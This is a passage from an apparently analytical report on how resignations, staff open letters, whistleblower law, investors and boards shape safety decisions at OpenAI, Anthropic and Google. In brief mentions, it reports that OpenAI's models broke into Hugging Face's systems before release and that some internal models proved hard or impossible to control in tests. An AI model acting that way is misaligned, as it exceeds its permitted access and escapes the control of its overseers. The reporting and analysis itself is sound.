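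Sutskever and Leike announced their resignations within days of each other in May 2024 but gave different public explanations. Sutskever expressed confidence that OpenAI would build safe AGI and mentioned a new project that meant a lot to him. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind." Fortune (2024) reported that he ended by telling his remaining colleagues he was counting on them to "ship" a change of culture. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

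Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and said that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. Their priority was testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a defensible approach to the research, but it leaves little reason to keep a team devoted to systems that do not exist yet.

OpenAI moved the researchers into its wider research organization. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took the possible benefits seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can hear about a problem early and perhaps change the design before anyone has promised customers a launch date. But she loses a separate budget, a manager whose main job is safety, and a team that would back her in a dispute. She will probably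 have more influence over small technical choices and less over whether a launch goes ahead.

### Reasons for going, and places to go

Several colleagues had left before Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, said that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI." William Saunders, who had spent three years there, resigned earlier that year. He told a Senate subcommittee that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI" (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*, 2024). He said that for long periods, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing, and that Superalignment's leaders and many of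 its key researchers had resigned after "struggling to get the resources they needed."

Kokotajlo and Saunders had both stopped expecting the company to behave well when the stakes rose, and they described this more than any single event. Outsiders can check a claim of weak security, at least in principle, but it is much harder for them to check whether a loss of trust is justified.

Not all of these researchers left in protest. Fortune (2024) listed Leopold Aschenbrenner among that spring's departures, but OpenAI had reportedly fired him for leaking information. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more people who had left, including Collin Burns, first author of the paper on the December 2023 experiments, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

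Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left in October 2024. The team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. OpenAI disbanded it when he left, and its staff were "distributed among other teams," Fortune (2024) reported. Brundage said he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry and to publish more freely. Obsolete's *End of an Era* notes that he had been among the first to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and that at least one other signatory later had second thoughts.

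OpenAI closed another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026. Despite its name, the team's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, not to research how to control AI, so its closure may not belong in a count of disbanded safety research teams. Its head, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI as chief futurist.

Most of the people who left OpenAI stayed in the field. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. Sutskever founded a startup that soon raised $1 billion (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. When researchers move to a rival, their old company loses their knowledge but the industry keeps it. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on which company builds the more dangerous system, and on whether the researchers have more say at their new company than they had at the old one.

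### Leaving to build a rival, and leaving the rival

Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more responsible company, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Dario Amodei has since explained that he thought it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who have a different one should go and carry it out, which in Hirschman's terms means choosing exit over voice.

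The founders gained control over a company's budget, schedules and staff, which no safety team inside OpenAI has had, but they also gave OpenAI a strong competitor. A founder who leaves over safety may run a more careful company and still increase the pressure on every company, including their own, to move quickly.

For several years Anthropic mostly avoided the public resignations that troubled OpenAI. In February 2026, though, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team and warned that "the world is in peril," which does not by itself accuse the company of anything. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that people who built safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within a week.

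Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on safety. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of "gambling with our lives." Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that, in Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first," believing that no rival would be as careful.

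Coxon told the reporter behind Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was afraid that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been there for only four months, so he may have missed things, but his statement still limits what anyone can infer from his exit. He was condemning the decision to race at all, and he did not report a skipped test or a false safety claim. He also gave up something to say it, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. (He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as sharply.)

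Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In the same reply, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best," but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to find one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, broadly supported Coxon's account and also stayed.

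Coxon and Hubinger therefore agree about the size of the danger and the lack of a solution, and their beliefs about risk would not have been enough to predict which of them would resign. They seem to disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Staying makes sense for someone who thinks that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place if it stopped, and that his own work lowers the risk. Coxon rejected the first belief, at least as an excuse. He did not think private companies should make the decision alone, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" and not keep their heads down.

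Hubinger's reply also conveyed information that a resignation cannot. He runs the work, so he knows whether a plan exists, and he could not dismiss the problem as somebody else's failure. Hirschman's view that an organization learns more from members who speak up ("voice") than from those who leave ("exit") fits this case well, though people listened to Hubinger mainly because somebody else had just left.

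Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for Leike's and about a million in two days for Sharma's. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell," and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Leike had led a safety team and described specific failures, while Coxon had done neither, so the size of the audience doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger over data centers had made people ready to listen, and that a belief can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

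The effect on the companies is harder to judge. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. But Pachocki had published OpenAI's most prominent call for a slowdown before Coxon resigned, so the idea was already circulating among senior people.

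### What steady leaving does to a workforce

Departures can change the makeup of a company's staff even when nobody notices them individually. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 staff, 30 percent are strongly concerned about catastrophic risk. Each year, 20 percent of the concerned staff and 10 percent of everyone else leave. The company fills every vacancy, and 20 percent of the recruits are strongly concerned.

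| Year | Concerned staff who leave | Other staff who leave | Concerned recruits | Concerned staff at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 26 | 266 |
| 2 | 53 | 73 | 25 | 238 |
| 3 | 48 | 76 | 25 | 215 |

After three years, the share of concerned staff has fallen from 30 percent to about 21.5 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind and no manager has pushed anyone out. If the same rates continued indefinitely, the share would settle at about 11 percent.

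Hiring causes part of the fall. Even if concerned staff left at the same 10 percent rate as everyone else, their share would drop to about 27 percent in three years, because the recruits are less worried on average than the people they replace. A company that wanted to keep its balance of opinion would have to monitor both hiring and departures.

Growth can hide a fall in the share of employees who are concerned about safety. Obsolete reports that OpenAI went from 770 employees to 1,700 in about a year. Suppose nobody left and the invented shares applied to those real totals, with 30 percent of existing staff and 20 percent of new hires concerned. The number of concerned employees would rise 80 percent, from 231 to 417, while their share would fall from 30 percent to under 25. A spokesperson could truthfully say that more employees than ever were worried about safety. The safety work might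 well improve, because research needs a certain number of people, but a threat to walk out would be weaker because it depends more on the share.

The arithmetic also treats all concerned employees as interchangeable. Superalignment lost a great deal when Sutskever left, but the table would count him as one person out of 300. And the invented gap between 20 and 10 percent may not exist at a given company. Marks wrote that at AI companies, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This is one manager's impression, not a survey, but if he is right about Anthropic, it still has worried people in senior roles after years of departures.

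### From departures to neglect

Lawfare argued that "it would seem" the best explanation for the end of Superalignment was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The team's refused requests for chips and Leike's firsthand account support this. The departures are weaker evidence, because safety researchers also leave careful companies.

A careful company may lose more employees who are strongly concerned about safety than a less careful one does. Suppose one company employs 300 such people and loses 10 percent of them in a year, while another employs 50 and loses 40 percent. The first loses 30 and the second loses 20, so a newspaper that counts resignations would wrongly rank the first company as worse. To compare companies, an outsider needs at least the rate at which these employees leave.

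Departures of safety staff at OpenAI in 2024 can be roughly compared with departures among its founders. Kokotajlo estimated that half of the company's AI safety staff had left within several months. Fortune reported that only three of its eleven founders remained after nearly nine years, which works out at about 14 percent leaving per year. By this comparison, safety staff were leaving unusually fast. But the estimate came from a critic who had himself quit, it depends on who counts as safety staff, and eleven founders are a poor comparison group. A better one would be engineers of similar seniority who had joined at about the same time and did other work, over the same months, at OpenAI and its rivals. The companies have not published such figures. A fair comparison would also need to separate resignations from dismissals such as Aschenbrenner's, and from transfers like those of the Superalignment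 staff, who kept their jobs after losing their team.

Low turnover would not prove much either. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, anyone who criticized the company risked losing their shares, so employees who left quietly were not necessarily content. Money also affects when people leave. Nolan reported that by September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees who have worried for years may stay until they can sell their shares and then leave all at once, even if the company's conduct has not changed.

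The companies say safety work has continued and spread. OpenAI now has a head of safety who oversees specialists in several types of danger, and it has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. Shortly before Coxon left, Anthropic said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension." None of this shows how much computing power safety work gets or who can delay a launch for safety reasons.

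Following the work is often more useful than following the people. If a researcher resigns and a successor continues the same experiments with the same number of chips, the company has lost some skill but has not dropped the subject. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, described the opposite as a witness for Musk's side at the 2026 trial. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told the team's members that they could look for other posts in the company, Piedmont Exedra reported. Campbell looked but did not see a way to keep doing the work she wanted to do, so she left. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfill its mission if nobody did that work.

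## Employee open letters and whistleblowing

Employees who don't want to resign can object together, and staff at frontier AI companies have published several open letters since 2024. Managers can safely ignore a letter unless refusing the signers will lead to something worse, such as resignations, lost customers or trouble with a regulator. They also weigh the drawbacks of giving in. The consequences of refusing and of giving in both change over time, so the same company can respond to similar letters in opposite ways.

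### Google in 2018 and 2026

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, though it removed that pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 more than 600 employees, many of them at Google DeepMind, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to oppose a contract for classified military work. The Decoder reported that Google signed the contract the same day.

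*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports current and former employees' explanations for the difference. Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had weakened employees' influence. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. A Google DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues didn't know about the contract because the company had never clearly told them about it. Among Google's competitors, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had cut off Anthropic for refusing them. Google's employees therefore had less leverage than before, and the company had more to lose by giving in to them.

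About 1,000 people eventually signed, according to the same researcher, or roughly 0.5 percent of the nearly 200,000 employees at Google's parent company, Alphabet. That figure understates their importance if most of them build AI models, since Google DeepMind is only a small part of Alphabet. But whatever the percentage, Pichai could not tell from the letter how many signers were ready to quit. If each resignation cost the company $5 million (an invented figure), losing 2 percent of the signers would cost $100 million and losing 20 percent would cost $1 billion. OpenAI's staff letter of November 2023 was more convincing because the signers had job offers from Microsoft.

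### Concessions with outside help

The letters since then differ widely in what the signers wanted and whom they were trying to persuade.

| Letter | Signers | Demand | Cost of refusing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 13, including 5 current employees | AI companies should let staff warn outsiders about risks | Bad publicity | OpenAI had already dropped its exit agreements, and bills in Congress take up some of the other demands |
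| Court brief, April 2025 | 12 former OpenAI employees | A judge should consider their case against OpenAI's restructuring | None for the judge | The judge turned the brief down, but OpenAI soon changed its plan |
| "We Will Not Be Divided," February 2026 | Nearly 900 from Google and OpenAI | Both companies should refuse certain military uses of AI | Resignations and lost customers | Both companies signed contracts, and OpenAI renegotiated part of its own |
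| Letter to Pichai, April 2026 | More than 600, later about 1,000 | Google should not sign a classified military contract | Some resignations | Google signed the same day |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 from several companies | The US government should support work on ways to slow AI | None for the companies | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

OpenAI has made concessions to its staff critics at least three times since 2024, each time while people outside the company were also pressing it. One concerned its exit agreements. When Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested shares unless he promised never to disparage the company, and he refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits press coverage with making OpenAI back down, since the law gave him little protection.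 The company removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from them.

Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on June 4, 2024, after OpenAI had backed away from its non-disparagement agreements. They asked AI companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to tolerate open criticism by staff, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body of experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed. They accepted that employees should try an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists.

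Eleven of the thirteen signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signers for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants to know how dangerous OpenAI's conduct was, but the signers argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving such details. All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names, which suggests that some staff still feared retaliation weeks after the company had changed its exit terms.

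OpenAI's second concession concerned its plan to free its for-profit business from the nonprofit's control. In April 2025 twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that OpenAI was betraying the mission that had attracted them. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a declaration by one of them, Todor Markov, who called the company's charter "a smoke screen" for attracting idealistic talent and accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit agreements. Markov's claims call for caution because he had gone to work for Anthropic, but he also said that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares, which would lose value if Musk won.

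Former employees can no longer threaten to quit, so they can offer only information and credibility. On May 1, the judge in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) refused their brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. Four days later, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It credited talks with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

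Former employees may still have contributed to that decision. The month before, a group of them had petitioned the same two attorneys general, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE (2025). The signers argued that the restructuring would take away the officials' power to oversee OpenAI, which gave the officials a reason of their own to object. OpenAI had little reason to credit its critics, so its silence about them is weak evidence that they made no difference. Unlike the former employees, though, the attorneys general could cause OpenAI serious trouble.

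The third concession followed "We Will Not Be Divided," a letter in which Google and OpenAI staff backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the signers as saying that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in." They wrote that this would work only while nobody knew where the others stood, so the letter was partly a way for employees of competing companies to tell each other their positions. They asked both companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight.

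The letter had just over 200 signatures on February 26. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total approached 900 by March. OpenAI signed its own contract with the Pentagon anyway, within hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT.

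Altman then went back to the Pentagon. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes new wording that ruled out intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government buys from brokers. Altman told his staff that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy." He was responding to staff, customers and the public at once, so it is impossible to say how much the signatures contributed. Google faced less public anger over its contract two months later and conceded less, and it agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request.

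Senior staff also supported Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that more than 30 employees of the two companies had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. They included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who signed in a personal capacity.

### A letter that a chief executive signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might need more time, they said, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions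 needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the AI staff wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement does not list the tools needed for a joint slowdown, but it would presumably require a way to check that rivals had slowed and an agreement on who decides when it begins and ends.

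The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day to 1,171. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of his co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Jan Leike, who had left the company complaining about "shiny products." Other signers included Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google.

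This makes it hard to describe the dispute over AI risk as staff against management. Amodei can direct Anthropic's research and delay its launches, so his reason for signing was not a lack of influence inside his company. He and the other executives apparently felt constrained by their competitors. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The one-actor model explains this quite well, since a company with a single set of aims could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

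The companies' official responses to the letter varied more than their leaders' signatures did. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment, although its chief scientist, Zhao, had signed, and that Google did not immediately respond. Zhao's signature therefore did not establish Meta's position.

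John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who was then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. How much that helps depends on what each company would do if it could count on the others. For example, suppose two companies each score 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race, and a company that slows down alone scores 0. If a company that races while its rival slows down scores 3, each will slow down as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so learning that the rival's leaders want to slow down could change its decision. If racing while the rival slows down scores 5, each company will race whatever the other does, and only enforcement will stop them. Executives in either position could have signed the statement, because it didn't commit them to anything.

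For the same reason, the letter put little direct pressure on the signers' employers. Google had to accept or reject a contract in April, but a company could endorse *Pacing the Frontier* and start a larger training run the same day without contradicting itself. Asking the government to act could even give executives an excuse to wait for it. Schulman seems to have seen this problem, because he added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate "even before" the government gets involved. But he made that request in a personal comment, not in the text that 1,171 people signed.

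The letter could still put pressure on companies indirectly. If the government helps build the tools, it may later require companies to use them. Executives who have signed will also find it harder to tell their staff that a slowdown is unthinkable. A researcher at Anthropic who argues for a delay can now cite a letter that the chief executive signed.

Congress has since shown some interest, though perhaps not because of the letter. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that three senators were working on an AI safety bill in September. Semafor's sources said Jacob Coxon's resignation was the main motive. If they are right, his resignation influenced these senators more than the letter's 1,171 signatures did, although the letter may have made them more willing to believe him.

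### Reporting a danger alone

An open letter suits an opinion that many employees share. But an employee who has seen an alarming test result may be the only person able to report it, so she would not have the protection of signing alongside many colleagues.

American law gives little protection to AI company employees who warn of dangers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch explain that the United States has no single federal whistleblower law, and that private employees are generally protected only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, but a company can build a dangerous AI system without breaking any law. *A Right to Warn* had made the same complaint two years earlier.

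California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, partly fills this gap. It protects employees only when they report a catastrophic danger, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone in Coxon's former job, which was training models rather than testing them, might therefore not be covered.

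SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and inform its officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. In 2023 OpenAI's directors learned of their executives' complaints through a self-deleting email, so a standing procedure would be an improvement. But quarterly reports would be too slow for some decisions, because a company could finish a week of tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and launch the model long before the next one.

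In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires organizations with at least 50 workers to have internal reporting channels and forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. To be protected, an employee must therefore connect her concern to a legal duty, but the Act does require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. It is less clear how much these rules help an engineer working in San Francisco under a California contract.

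The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report dangers without identifying a broken law. An employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, either inside the company or to the government, and would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. Federal employees have had a similar standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before applying it. The bill would also stop companies from forcing such disputes into private arbitration.

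The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and that referral was still its latest action in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 outside groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favor of the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill the next month over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. Congress was still working on the defense bill at the start of December.

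In June 2026, Rep. Obernolte's office published another proposal, the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which includes a section against retaliation toward AI whistleblowers. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That could remove California's whistleblower protections, depending on the final wording.

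Even under a strong law, an employee would still have to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in a case like this, and that other employees will draw their own conclusions. Those employees may suspect retaliation even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because they can see that the dismissal followed her objections but can't see her personnel file.

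### What two dozen sources can show

Employees who fear retaliation can talk to a reporter anonymously. In November 2026, Mills of Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

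Some of these employees distrusted their leaders. Researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety, and employees could share that fear even if they differed in how confident they were about a technical fix. Several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Only four months earlier, some of the most senior people at both companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but executives and researchers who agree that the world needs a way to slow down can still disagree about a particular launch.

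An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Neither reply contradicts what the employees said about the models. Anthropic's point about internal models is also an argument against keeping the strongest models inside the company, since OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems before their release.

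Two dozen people can establish that a debate exists and what its main positions are, especially if they independently describe the same tests or meetings. Named employees have also said similar things in public. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote in September that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe."

The number of employees who talk to a reporter is very weak evidence of how many agree with them, because worried people have more reason to talk. If 10 percent of a company's staff hold a worry and are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to talk about it, about 69 percent of the people the reporter hears from will be worried. The number of sources can also understate how common a worry is. If the worried employees have the most unvested shares, fear of losing them may keep many silent.

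Signatures have a different weakness. A signed letter shows that at least that many people were willing to put their names to it, but the number depends on how risky it was to sign. A current OpenAI employee who signed *A Right to Warn* was taking a risk. An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was agreeing with her chief executive, so her signature is weaker evidence of what she would say in a dispute with him.

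A staff survey could measure opinion better if an outside organization ran it, asked about a specific decision and published the response rate. It could also protect people who don't trust promises of anonymity. Each employee would privately flip a coin before answering whether the company's strongest model is too dangerous to release, then answer yes on heads and truthfully on tails. A yes would therefore not reveal for certain what that person believes. If 65 percent answer yes, about 50 points come from the coin and 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 30 percent of the staff hold the view. With 1,000 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about 6 points. Managers could run such a survey in an afternoon, but they might have to explain the result to their directors.

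## Investors, owners and governing boards

Training a new AI model takes a great deal of money, so investors, shareholders and suppliers of computing power can influence a company's decisions in ways that most employees cannot. Some can vote or appoint directors, and some release their money only on conditions. Employees who own shares have a reason to care about the company's valuation, long computing contracts must be paid whether or not a model launches, and a stock-market listing adds the expectations of outside investors.

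Investors' influence is easy to overstate, because an investor who would profit from a launch has not necessarily asked for one. The best evidence of influence is a written condition followed by the change it required. Outsiders who know only that someone stood to gain are guessing, although some of those guesses are reasonable.

### SoftBank's deadline

In October 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that let them ask for it back if the company did not become a more conventional for-profit within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed to lead a $40 billion round. OpenAI would get $10 billion at first and the rest by the end of the year, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31.

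OpenAI restructured on October 28, and SoftBank paid the last of the money in December. Investors exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares with no limit on profit. SoftBank's condition and the restructuring are both documented, but SoftBank probably influenced when OpenAI restructured more than whether it did. OpenAI's executives wanted to convert anyway and had published a plan to do so three months before SoftBank set its terms.

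SoftBank also accepted less than that plan offered. Under the plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the business. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with two attorneys general, and SoftBank paid anyway. SoftBank had made $20 billion conditional on the company's legal form, but it was flexible about who controlled the company.

Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion, with $10 billion available immediately and $30 billion contingent on milestones, according to Nolan (2026). If the milestones are commercial, an Anthropic executive considering delaying a model would have to weigh the risk to the next payment as well as the lost sales. This is an inference from the deal's structure, and no public evidence shows that the deal has delayed or hurried a model.

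### What two attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, oversee charities. They could have gone to court if they thought the nonprofit was giving away its assets or abandoning its purpose, so OpenAI needed them not to object.

Under the October 2025 recapitalization, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft received about 27 percent, worth $135 billion, and staff and other investors got the remaining 47 percent. Despite its minority stake, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

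The attorneys general also obtained several conditions about safety. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee is now part of the Foundation and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who were not on that board.

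The committee improves on the release review, where the chief executive decides and his own appointees advise him. He did not grant the committee its authority to stop a launch and cannot withdraw it, and OpenAI has promised two states that it will keep that authority in place. But a launch goes ahead unless the committee acts, so the committee has to hear about a problem in time.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, which makes it harder for them to act as a check on it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before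 the one-year deadline. He attends the business's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The timing suggests that the condition contributed to his appointment, though OpenAI may have wanted him anyway.

Nobody has reported the committee stopping a release. When OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, the credit went to researchers who had raised concerns during testing. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact." That is a little harsh, since the committee has had this power for only a year. It may also have changed decisions without the public knowing, by asking for another test. Aprill complains that outsiders can hardly tell, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish much about how it governs itself.

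The safety conditions could also change. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement after finding that its structure lowered its share price in a future listing. That is speculation, but the conditions work only as long as the two attorneys general and their successors are willing to enforce them. SoftBank's deadline, by contrast, needed no further enforcement once OpenAI had met it.

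### DeepMind asks for independence

DeepMind's founders sought similar protections from Google, an owner that already had what it needed. Google bought the London company in 2014 for a reported £400 million. It promised the founders that it would not use their technology for weapons and would set up an ethics board, but it never named the board's members.

They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure like those nonprofits use, arguing that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks, Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

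Google had paid for DeepMind's research throughout. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. An independent DeepMind would still have needed funding on that scale, and Google had little reason to provide it to a laboratory it no longer controlled. Google's refusal to let DeepMind become independent is documented, but the claim that money was the main reason is an inference.

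Because OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity, public officials had legal standing to object on its behalf. DeepMind's founders lacked that advantage. Their company was a wholly owned subsidiary, so they could only argue or leave. By 2026 Google was signing a classified military contract despite the objections of many DeepMind employees and the promise about weapons that the founders had obtained in 2014.

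### Seven seats at Anthropic

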